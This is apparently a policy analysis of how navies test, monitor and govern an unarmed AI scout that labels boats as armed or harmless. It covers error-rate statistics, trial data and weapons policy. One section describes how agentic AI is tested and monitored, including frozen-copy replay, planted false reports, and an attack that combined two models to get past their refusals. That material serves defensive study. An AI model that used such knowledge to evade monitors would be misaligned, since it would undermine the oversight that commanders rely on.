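Suppose the scout labels 300 boats in a trial and gets them all right. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct labels in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. For n encounters without an error, the highest plausible error rate p comes from:

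(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing with 95% confidence that an unmanned scout makes fewer than one error in a thousand encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, and more if it makes any. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on an error rate at about 3/n after n trials without an error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

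| Errors in the trial | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1% | Encounters needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A good classifier can easily fail a short trial. If the scout's true error rate is 0.5%, half the 1% target, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 encounters without an error. A navy that plans for exactly 300 will probably have to extend the trial or reject a system that meets its standard.

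Testers also need separate totals for armed and harmless boats. If only 2% of small craft are armed, testers would have to watch about 15,000 passing boats to see 300 armed ones, so they have to stage most encounters with armed boats.

The captain's earlier calculation assumed that the classifier flags 5% of harmless boats. If that figure came from a trial in which it flagged 15 of 300, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the chance that a flagged craft is armed is between 19% and 38%, and altering course is justified throughout that range. If two independent sensors with the same error rates both flag the craft, the chance is between 72% and 95%. The threshold for firing was 83%, so the trial is too small to show whether two flags are enough. The testers would need about 2,300 harmless boats to find out, assuming the classifier still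 flagged 5% of them.

Some statisticians would combine a trial with earlier evidence instead of quoting an upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a cautious limit can backfire when used in a later decision. Suppose the scout's previous software mislabelled 2 boats in 100 and the new version mislabels none in 300. Counting both records equally gives 2 errors in 400, a best estimate of 0.5%, compared with an upper limit of 1% from the new trial alone. An inflated false-alarm rate would make a captain slower to fire on a fishing boat, but also slower to turn away from an attack craft. The method works only if the old record applies to the new software, and a supplier has an interest in choosing a flattering record.

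### Repeated runs in one place

All these totals hold only if the encounters are independent. If one hired trawler passes the scout 300 times in the same bay on one sunny afternoon, the testers learn very little about boats in general.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping shrinks the useful size of a sample. For groups of m encounters, with a correlation ρ between encounters in the same group, it is:

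design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose testers run 30 encounters a day for ten days, and encounters on the same day have a correlation of 0.1 because they share the light, the sea conditions and some of the boats. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 encounters give about as much information as 77 independent ones. If the trial has no errors, testers can conclude only that the error rate is below about 4%. Running five encounters a day for 60 days, also 300 in total, would give about as much information as 214 independent ones and lower that limit to about 1.4%.

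Testers cannot measure the correlation between errors from a trial with no errors, so they have to borrow a value from other trials or assume one. Spreading the encounters over more days, places and boats is safer, but it makes the trial slower and more expensive.

### What unmanned-vessel trials have measured

The US Navy has published more about how its unmanned vessels navigate than about how well they identify what their sensors detect. In Integrated Battle Problem 23.2, an exercise that ended in January 2024, four vessels covered 46,651 nautical miles, with stops in Hawaii, Papua New Guinea, Japan and Australia. Crews were aboard to intervene when necessary. DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing ‘inappropriate’ interactions at sea* reports figures from the programme manager, Captain Scot Searles.

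| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Encounters under the collision rules | 183 |
| Handled as expected | Over 80% |
| Inappropriate responses | 14 |
| Human interventions | 157 |
| Interventions of concern | 48 |
| Of these, caused by sensing and perception | 17 |

The 14 inappropriate responses occurred in about 8% of the encounters. In one, a contact emerged from an antenna's blind spot and the vessel reacted too slowly for the person in charge on board. In another, rough seas produced more and more false contacts, and the vessel kept manoeuvring to avoid them. Heavy rain could also make a wave or a cloud look solid.

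The counts are more useful than the accompanying rates, which imply different operating hours. One intervention of concern every 42 hours implies about 2,000 hours of operation, but Valenti (2024), in *Stormy seas*, reports one intervention of any kind every 28 hours, which implies about 4,400. Valenti also criticises the Navy for not counting sensing faults in bad weather as problems with the vessels' autonomy. The criticism is fair, since a vessel that steers to avoid boats that aren't there would also report them to the frigate.

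By April 2024 the Navy had collected nearly 10,000 hours of autonomy data over more than 100,000 nautical miles. These published figures don't measure how well the systems identify other vessels. An unmanned vessel can avoid a collision without determining whether the other boat is armed, and thousands of hours on an empty ocean may include very few encounters that test whether the system labels other vessels correctly.

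Published accounts of later trials have not filled this gap. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) reports that two small vessels made by the shipbuilder HII completed government-led assessments of their autonomy and tests in degraded conditions. It mentions software that recognises and identifies contacts, but not how often the software is right. The Joint Staff's 2025 demonstration also came without a published error rate. Secrecy partly explains this. DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)* says that its assessment of the Marine Corps vessel is classified, so better unpublished figures may exist.

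Seven companies have been testing medium-sized unmanned vessels since the summer of 2026. The Navy asked for vessels that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves. In The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), Josh Richards points out that a long voyage demonstrates a vessel's engineering, but commanders learn how they can use it when communications degrade by operating it repeatedly alongside destroyers and Marines. These joint trials are also more likely than a long voyage to reveal what happens when a crew relies on a mislabeled track.

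### Testing software that chooses its own sources

Unlike a scout's classifier, which does one fixed job, agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps. It chooses which sources to consult and which tools to use, and it may keep a memory between sessions. In June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, launched Agent Network and promised rigorous testing. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

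Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods could support promises of this kind. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that agents weaken all eight, including the assumptions that repeated trials are independent and that a result stays valid until somebody changes the system.

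One scenario is an agent that maintains the common operational picture for a group of warships. It looks for gaps in the picture and chooses which platforms to query. If testers add fog, the agent may query a satellite instead of a scout. The testers have then changed both the weather and the agent's sources, and cannot easily tell which caused a different result.

The agent also passes its picture of the situation to each new watch without marking which parts it inferred. Suppose it infers on Monday that a boat is armed because the boat is travelling with an attack craft. On Tuesday the new watch sees "armed" and cannot tell that nobody saw a gun. The agent's memory now affects its behaviour, but ordinary procedures do not call for a retest because the software version has not changed.

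Richard and colleagues recommend replacing the broad claim that a system works with narrower claims that testers can support. A navy would approve an agent for one role under stated conditions, much as developers of automated cars specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. Wartime conditions are harder to specify because an enemy is trying to change them. Testers would also examine how the agent reached its answer. An agent might label a boat correctly after counting the same report twice, and a test that scored only the label would miss the mistake.

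Testers would first run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, so that they could later tell a real change from ordinary variation. Even identical starts can lead to different results because each step feeds the next. During service, the navy could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and replay a sample of live inputs through it. If the working agent's results differed from the copy's by more than the usual variation, that would suggest that what the working agent had accumulated since approval was affecting its results. Testers could also plant a false report and follow it from one agent to the next.

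Approving each agent separately is not enough, so Richard and colleagues support reopening approval whenever agents join or leave a team. They cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with under 3% of an attacker's harmful requests, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by combining them.

The paper reports no tests of its own, and many of the methods it collects come from recent preprints that nobody has tried in a military headquarters. It does not address whether a human supervisor could catch an agent's errors, which it calls the largest gap. It also excludes conventional machine learning, so it does not cover the scout's classifier. A frozen copy would reveal less about such a classifier, since a classifier without memory should give the same answer to the same image every time. Replaying stored images could expose a fault in the scout's processor, but not a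 change in the sea around the scout.

### Checks during operations

Once the scout is in service, the crew rarely knows what each contact really was, so it has to rely on indirect checks.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-health report | Failed camera, lost navigation signal | Wrong labels from a working camera | Built-in equipment tests are documented; DOT&E plans more for software |
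| Known friendly craft | Wrong positions, false alarms | Failure to recognise an enemy | Documented in exercises; a proposal for daily use |
| Independent sensor | Errors in one sensor | Errors that both share | Documented for positions; less so for labels |
| Alarm for changed conditions | Fog, unfamiliar traffic | Slow changes, good disguises | Common for input data in civilian industry; a proposal for agents' behaviour |
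| Retest after an update | Faults in a new version | Changes without a new version | Documented practice |
| Withdrawal rule | Continued reliance after a warning | Faults that trigger no warning | A proposal for AI-generated labels |

A health report has to reach the people who use the tracks, and the Tornado's crew apparently had no warning that their transponder had failed.

The frigate's own boat is a convenient test case because the crew knows where it is and that it is harmless. Suppose the boat passes the scout ten times a day and the classifier normally wrongly flags 5% of those passes. If the crew investigates whenever it sees two or more flags in a day, it will investigate needlessly on about 9% of days. If a fault raises the false-alarm rate to 20%, the crew will investigate on about 62% of days. Passes by one boat in the same weather are not independent, so real performance would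 be worse. The check also can't show whether the classifier still recognises attack craft.

An alarm for changed conditions compares recent data with a baseline. If the baseline adapts, the alarm may gradually accept a failing system as normal, so Richard and colleagues advise pairing the adaptive baseline with a fixed one. For example, salt may build up on the scout's lens over a week without making any day's images look much worse than those from the day before. Comparing them with the first day's images would show the difference.

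Testers need a stored set of images with known answers to retest the software after an update. Suppose a new version corrects 20 old errors but makes 12 new ones, all on wooden fishing boats. It is more accurate overall but more dangerous to the owners of such boats. The test should run on the scout's own processor. Testers also need to add new images regularly, or developers will end up tuning the software to the old ones.

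### Withdrawing permission to rely on a label

These checks help only if a bad result changes what the crew may do. Richard and colleagues propose giving test evidence an expiry date, naming a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and reopening approval when a system's behaviour changes. They take the last idea partly from aviation and nuclear power. For the scout, a navy might write a rule with these parts:

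- The label may count towards a decision to fire only within the tested conditions and only with a current health report.
- The watch officer withdraws that permission if the scout fails a check or its data link drops.
- The crew may still use the track to point a camera or alter course.
- The label regains its status only after a fresh check, and the log records who restored it.

Nobody yet knows where to set the triggers, which Richard and colleagues list among the main unresolved problems. The thresholds in existing proposals have not had military validation. A trigger that is too sensitive would often withdraw good labels, and the crew might learn to ignore the rule, while one that is not sensitive enough would leave bad labels in use. An enemy who knew the rule could also jam the scout briefly to get its labels withdrawn. This would do less damage if the crew regularly practised working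 without them.

### When war will not wait

One objection is that a navy at war cannot spend months on trials. Staging 3,000 encounters at 20 a day takes 150 days, and the software may change in that time. The US Navy is already buying while it tests. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, reported an order for 30 vessels in September. DOT&E accepts that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office plans to gather data from early operational use, build diagnostics into software and rely more on simulation, which it says testers must keep checking against physical trials.

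The objection is a strong argument against demanding complete proof before any use. A navy can field the scout for low-risk work much sooner. Thirty independent encounters without an error show that the error rate is below about 10%, which is good enough for deciding where to point a camera. If crews then check ten contacts a day from each of a dozen scouts, the fleet will have 3,000 checked contacts in 25 days. These would be less informative than staged encounters, because crews check the contacts that worry them and may never learn what the others were. A navy that fields the scout early therefore needs a plan for checking some contacts at random.

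Urgency is a weaker reason for letting an untested label support a decision to fire. It may justify accepting more risk, but it doesn't make the label more accurate, and a commander who lacks test results should assume the label is less likely to be right. Lack of time also wasn't the whole problem in the earlier accidents. Training exercises had exposed the weakness of Patriot's IFF before the 2003 war, and telling the Gettysburg's new watch that the ship's IFF was faulty would have taken less than a minute.

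## What doctrine and policy require and what is proposed

A rule for withdrawing the scout's label would be the navy's own choice. Most published policies on military AI govern weapons. The scout carries none, so a policy helps the frigate's captain only if it also covers unarmed systems that supply tracks. The broader policies set out general principles but do not say when a captain may rely on a label.

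### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means a person can stop them before they do unacceptable damage.

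The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate", so a captain can't tell from it whether five seconds spent reading a label counts as appropriate judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the phrase was still unexplained. But the vague wording lets one rule cover both a homing torpedo and a swarm of drones. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive, says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the current version was written to adapt to new technologies.

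Other requirements are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off through clear procedures. The watch on the Gettysburg lacked this kind of status information when the ship's IFF failed. Relevant staff must also be able to audit the system's data sources, and testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts.

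Three senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. They check the test results, the legal review and the plans for monitoring the weapon in use. A modified weapon needs a new review if its software, targets, missions, operating environment or expected countermeasures have changed substantially. A similar rule for the scout might require new approval before the navy moved it from a sunny coast to a foggy one.

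The review has several exemptions, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

| Exempt from senior review | Example on or near the frigate |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | A missile fired at a contact the captain has chosen |
| Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, aimed at equipment | A gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself |
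| Supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles or vessels, aimed at equipment | A gun that protects an unmanned supply boat from drones |
| Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that picks which drone to jam |

### Whether the directive covers the scout

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, it therefore does not apply to the scout.

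The frigate's missile system is different, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that use autonomy to acquire, track and identify potential targets, or to point them out to operators. If engineers installed the scout's classifier in the frigate's own combat system, the classifier would become part of a weapon that the directive covers, and the directive's testing requirements would apply. If the same classifier runs on the scout and sends its label over Link 16, the directive probably doesn't cover it, although a wrong label would endanger a fishing crew equally in either case.

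The scout's label also does not affect how much review the missile needs. When the captain chooses the "armed attack craft" on the display and orders the crew to fire, a person has selected the target. The missile is therefore semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even if the captain knows nothing about the craft except its label. A weapon that the captain activated to search the area for any armed attack craft and fire by itself would be autonomous, because the directive does not count a type of target as a "specific target group". Yet similar software might identify the craft in both cases.

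One condition for approving an autonomous weapon comes close to covering information from outside the weapon. Before the weapon enters service, officials must verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in "data inputs" that could contribute to failures, and the scout's tracks could count as such an input. Weapons exempt from senior review also need monitoring, but that requirement mentions only changes in their design and operating environment.

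The directive mainly aims to prevent unintended engagements, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If the captain fires at a trawler labelled "armed attack craft", the missile hits the object the captain chose, but the captain did not intend to attack a trawler, so the definition probably covers the mistake. However, most of the duties to prevent such mistakes concern the missile's design and testing, and the missile in this example worked correctly.

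### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. It is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the 2023 provisions described above may no longer be current.

The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies, so it applies to the scout. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness includes performing adequately "outside intended operating conditions", which for the scout's classifier could mean fog or an unfamiliar type of boat. The memorandum also bars suppliers from materially modifying a system troops depend on unless the government knows and approves, so a manufacturer could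 not quietly replace the scout's classifier during a patrol. It contains no error rates, although it ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days.

Critics worry more about what a fast revision might remove. Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about any change that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). According to his office, one of the letter's six questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous or AI-enabled systems. That question matters for systems that supply tracks because friendly jets were the victims in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases. Horowitz was less worried about the update and expected the military to insist on reliable weapons, but wanted Congress to codify the human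 role in decisions to use force.

### The dispute over definitions

Part of the argument is about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn complain that people use the term for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. They think it is more useful to ask how much discretion a weapon has than whether it is autonomous. They write that since the 1980s, the Patriot missile system and some ship-mounted guns have been able to detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could.

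In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with coercive actions that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as unprecedented. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rupture partly to the difference between the company's term, "fully autonomous weapons", and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems". Neither term clearly covers a model that labels targets for people to approve.

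A Pentagon official added to the confusion by telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not require an operator to approve each attack, which is what "in the loop" usually means. It defines autonomous weapons as those that can engage targets without further input, and sets out how officials may approve such weapons.

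Proposed changes range from new definitions to modest corrections. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours an update. Even a better definition of an autonomous weapon would leave the scout outside the directive, because it is unarmed, whatever its software can do.

Congress may extend the rules beyond weapons. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Planning an attack could include deciding which contacts are hostile, so this provision might cover the scout's labels. But it repeats the directive's undefined phrase without describing what such judgment would look like. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep authority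 over lethal force with humans. The frigate's captain already has that authority, but may have to use it based on a bad label.

### The 2026 strategy and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mainly intended to get AI tools into use quickly. In his memorandum, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force across all components and told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association read this requirement as implying that the department would reassess earlier restraints. The strategy covers decision support as well as weapons, since its projects include Agent Network, the programme of AI agents for commanders described in the section on testing. The "any lawful use" standard does not help a captain decide whether to act on a doubtful label, because the law sets no numerical threshold.

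On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the mission officials have approved, which is to lead in autonomous warfare by working with industry "to rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission statement does not mention the quality of the information these systems produce. The new combatant command needs legislation, and planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

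The command could still affect how far captains can trust a scout. The same planning memo set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on robotics career fields and ratings. Sailors who spend years working with unmanned vessels would probably know their weaknesses better than a watch officer who has only read a manual. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command. If these components bought scouts without agreeing on what "armed" means, the fleet's labels would be harder to compare.

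### NATO, British and international texts

NATO members adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These apply to all military AI, including the scout. They resemble the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and repeated in Directive 3000.09. Under the American principle of reliability, an AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses. A navy would therefore have to state whether the scout's labels are for pointing cameras or for supporting a decision to fire.

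But neither list sets an acceptable error rate, and each NATO member decides how to apply the alliance's principles. A Canadian frigate could receive a track from an American scout whose makers tested it to a different standard, and the frigate's display would not show the difference.

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is closer to what the captain needs. It is a directive for the whole Ministry of Defence and isn't limited to weapons. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks, and defence organisations appoint senior officers to oversee responsible use. One British principle is that the relevant people should understand both a system and its outputs. A navy would struggle to meet this standard if it gave a captain a label without an error rate. But JSP 936 deals mainly with how the ministry develops and manages AI, and contains no threshold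 for a captain to apply at sea.

The blueprint from the 2024 international summit on responsible military AI (REAIM) in Seoul also covers military AI generally, not only weapons, and calls for personnel who can understand, explain and trace the AI's outputs. It is voluntary, and about 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China. At the next REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, which is also voluntary. The United States and China did not sign it.

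United Nations talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons, which recent drafts described as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. The scout identifies targets but engages nothing, so it would fall outside that description unless the navy connected it directly to a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn report that the negotiators recently agreed how to characterise these weapons but have not yet defined them. The negotiators have also moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). The new phrase is roughly as open to interpretation as the American one. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI as a whole, which affirmed that international law applies to it but set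 no technical standards.

China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but defined them very narrowly. Its position paper listed five characteristics, including that the weapon cannot be stopped once started and that it learns and expands its abilities by itself. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria technologically and logically implausible. Few militaries would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban on these terms would rule out very little, and it would not cover an unarmed scout. In 2021 China published a broader paper on military applications of AI, which called for keeping weapon systems under human control. Like the American directive, it does not specify how much a person must know about the target.

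| Text | Status | Does it cover an unarmed scout? | What it adds for the scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Binding on US forces | Probably not, unless its software is part of a weapon system | Little directly |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | Binding on US agencies | Yes | General demands for reliability and control |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Political commitment | Yes | Reliable, traceable AI with defined uses |
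| UK JSP 936, 2024 | Binding on UK defence | Yes | Risk assessment; people who understand its outputs |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Voluntary | Yes | Personnel who can trace its outputs |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Still under negotiation | Not unless it is part of a weapon | Little directly |
| China's position, 2018 | National position | No | Nothing |

### Weapons policy and the information behind a shot

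The texts with the most detailed requirements mostly leave out unmanned systems used for scouting, and the texts that do cover them are mostly general. Few detailed requirements therefore apply to the information these systems provide, even when people rely on it to decide how to use a weapon.

Some of the separation is deliberate. Horowitz and Kahn divide military action into the decision to start an operation, the choice of targets during it, and the use of particular weapons. AI that helps choose targets belongs to the second stage, and they stress that it is not a weapon system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, further distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, and argue that criticisms of one kind of system may not apply to another. The scout processes intelligence, so it is two steps away from a weapon.

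There are good reasons not to call everything that influences a shot a weapon. Hepworth and colleagues point out that software combining sensor data into a common picture does not recommend or decide anything. It influences the commander's thinking, but so does all other information. If Directive 3000.09 covered everything with such influence, a navy might have to review its charts and weather forecasts as weapons.

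Unlike a weather forecast, a label such as "armed attack craft" can be most of the reason for firing. The school in Minab was misidentified in the records before anyone launched a missile, and stricter rules for the missile would not have corrected that error.

Defenders of the current rules can reply that targeting law and command responsibility already cover these mistakes. The official who spoke to NOTUS took this position, saying that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The captain must do everything feasible to verify the target, whether the first report came from a person or a neural network.

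This is right about the captain's duty, but the captain can verify only what the available equipment and time allow. Other people decided months earlier whether the scout's display would show its error rate and whether it would keep the image on which a label is based. Targeting law applies to some of those people, since a force has to take precautions in planning as well as in firing, but it does not specify how many fishing boats to include in a trial. Additional Protocol I also requires a legal review of new weapons and new "means or method" of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only supplies information counts.

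The Patriot case shows why a duty on the person firing is not enough. A more conscientious crew might have waited before firing on the Tornado, but it could not have changed the overly broad classification rules that engineers had written into the system.

The Pentagon could close much of the gap by applying three of the directive's existing requirements to any software whose labels may count towards a decision to fire: realistic testing, visible system status, and a new review after a substantial change. The main objection is that this would delay useful sensors. But a scout that the navy used only to point cameras would be exempt, so it could enter service while testing continued.

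### Judging the whole system, not only the software

Three recent proposals deal more directly with when a commander should trust a machine. One comes from C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College, who also led the earlier study *Trusting AI*. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that past accuracy is not a sufficient basis for trust. If a classifier reports a tank, someone can check the sensor data. But when AI predicts what an enemy intends, there may be nothing to check the prediction against. Results can also mislead, because the best available plan can fail and a plan can succeed for bad reasons.

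Pfaff proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures fits its environment. Representational fit means that the arrangement makes the situation easier to understand. Inferential fit means that it helps people form plausible explanations, and adaptive fit means that feedback improves their decisions over time.

Pfaff illustrates the approach with armoured vehicles in a valley. Software flags their spacing as unusual because it is too wide for defence but too irregular for attack. The staff treat the flag as a reason to investigate rather than a conclusion. They consider whether the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences, and then tell the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one explanation or the other.

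The frigate's captain would similarly ask what else could explain a fast craft with something long on its deck, and which observation would separate the explanations. Altering course and watching the craft's response may help. Suppose that 80% of armed craft would turn to follow the frigate, while only 10% of harmless craft would turn the same way by chance. If the craft follows, the chance that it is armed rises from 27% to about 75%, which is still below the 83% threshold for firing. If it does not follow, the chance falls to about 8%. The turn was already justified as a precaution, so getting this evidence takes little extra effort.

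A serious weakness of this approach is that a plausible explanation can be wrong, and people may fit new evidence to it, as the petty officer on the Vincennes may have done. Pfaff recognises that relying on experience can reinforce bias, and wants systems that make uncertainty visible and encourage people to test their explanations. A navy would have to find out in exercises whether a system does this, because the captain cannot measure fit in the 20 minutes before an attack.

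Pfaff's argument also applies more to intent than to identity. Someone can check whether the craft carries a gun, so measured error rates remain the best basis for trusting the label. Pfaff designed the framework for problems much more like judging whether the craft means to attack. A navy should probably use the framework in addition to error rates.

### Handling the scout like a working dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque AI systems to working dogs. A dog handler cannot explain what happens in the dog's brain, but learns how it behaves, when it is likely to make mistakes and which tasks suit it. The handler remains responsible for what the dog does. Wood argues that people who use opaque systems in war should see themselves as handlers, and that this would make the line of responsibility clearer. The comparison is a starting point, and Wood accepts that machines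 and animals differ in many ways.

Wood also distinguishes several kinds of trust, drawing on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Performance trust concerns whether something is capable and reliable, while moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. People may have one kind of trust in a system without the other. For example, a targeting system that often holds back from striking may look unreliable, but the reason may be that its designers built in protection for civilians. Trust also depends on the mission. An army fighting another army might trust a highly lethal drone, but peacekeepers might not.

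Under this view, the captain should not rely on the label until someone who knows the scout has considered it. That person might say that the scout often mistakes net haulers for guns when the sun is low. Without such a person on board, the captain should treat the label only as a reason to look again. A captain who has worked with the scout on patrols against smugglers should also be careful about trusting it in a war, where a wrong label could lead to a missile launch.

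The experiment with sixty command teams gives this view some support, because knowing when the software was likely to fail helped operators. The F-16 simulator results are less encouraging, because participants' trust largely followed their first impressions. A handler may therefore learn the wrong lesson from familiarity with a system, especially without feedback.

Experience is also a poor guide to rare events. If 2% of small craft are armed, a handler who checks 200 boats will meet about four armed ones. The handler can learn the scout's common false alarms from those checks, but four armed boats are far too few to show which attack craft it misses. To learn that, the handler needs the results of staged trials.

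The comparison with dogs has other limits. A software update can change a scout's behavior overnight, whereas a dog changes slowly. A dog handler usually works with one dog, but the US Navy wants one person to control a dozen vessels. A good handler can often see from a dog's posture that it is unsure, while the scout gives only a confidence score, which may be high when the label is wrong.

Wood thinks that trust and teamwork in war and medicine cannot be reduced to "simple lists of 'dos and don'ts'". This is true of the relationship as a whole, but short rules are still useful. A tired watch officer who has never worked with the scout can follow "ignore the label if the horizon is not visible", and a handler is the right person to write that rule.

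### Delegating to the scout

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and how much risk to accept, then leaves them to decide how to do it. NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command. Hepworth and colleagues propose extending it to machines under the name "meaningful human command". They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes a person manages every step of a machine with little autonomy, which becomes impractical as machines become more capable.

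Australian doctrine, the paper's main example, bases trust on competence at an assigned task. A captain would therefore come to trust the scout one task at a time. After it had spotted boats reliably, the captain might let it choose which ones to approach, but would not on that basis let it decide which were armed.

In an essay published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Jules Hurst argues that algorithms that identify objects should run unsupervised only if a mistake would do little harm compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can limit the risk. Using an unmanned scout's identification to point a camera easily meets this test, but using it to fire a missile does not unless other checks make a mistake very unlikely.

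Before the patrol, the frigate's captain might order the scout to approach contacts and alert the watch on its own, but to send an image with every "armed" label. The label would count towards a decision to fire only if another kind of sensor supported it. The captain would then have settled most questions about how to use the label before the fast craft appeared.

Setting a risk limit for the whole patrol can also reveal a danger that is easy to miss when each shot is judged separately. Suppose the captain's rule is to fire whenever two independent sensors flag a craft, and a craft flagged by both is 87% likely to be armed. Out of every 1,000 small craft, about 2.45 harmless ones will get two flags. If the frigate meets 200 small craft during the patrol and makes no further checks, it has about a 39% chance of firing on at least one harmless boat, a risk few captains would accept. To cut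 that chance to 1%, false double flags would have to be about 50 times rarer.

Unlike a junior officer who understands the captain's purpose, a scout cannot notice that its orders no longer suit the situation and ask about them. It will keep labelling boats after a ceasefire unless someone tells it to stop. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this problem by marking several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. Australian doctrine also treats trust as mutual, which makes little sense for a classifier.

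Talking about allocating risk to a machine can also be misleading, because the risk falls on the fishermen who might be shot at and the sailors who might be attacked. The captain can delegate surveillance, but still has to decide how much risk those people should bear.

### When the track leaves the ship

All three proposals work best for a commander who knows the system. A captain 50 km away who receives the scout's track over Link 16 will see it labelled "armed attack craft", but may have no handler for the scout, may not have taken part in the exercises that tested it and may not know the limits the frigate's captain set.

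One remedy would be to send each track with the limits on its use, much as the EUROCONTROL format sends a validation bit with an aircraft's code. Two bits could distinguish four permitted uses, such as pointing sensors, manoeuvring, warning and supporting a decision to fire. This would add very little data, but changing a standard that many countries' ships and aircraft use could take years. The navies would also have to agree on what the four values meant.

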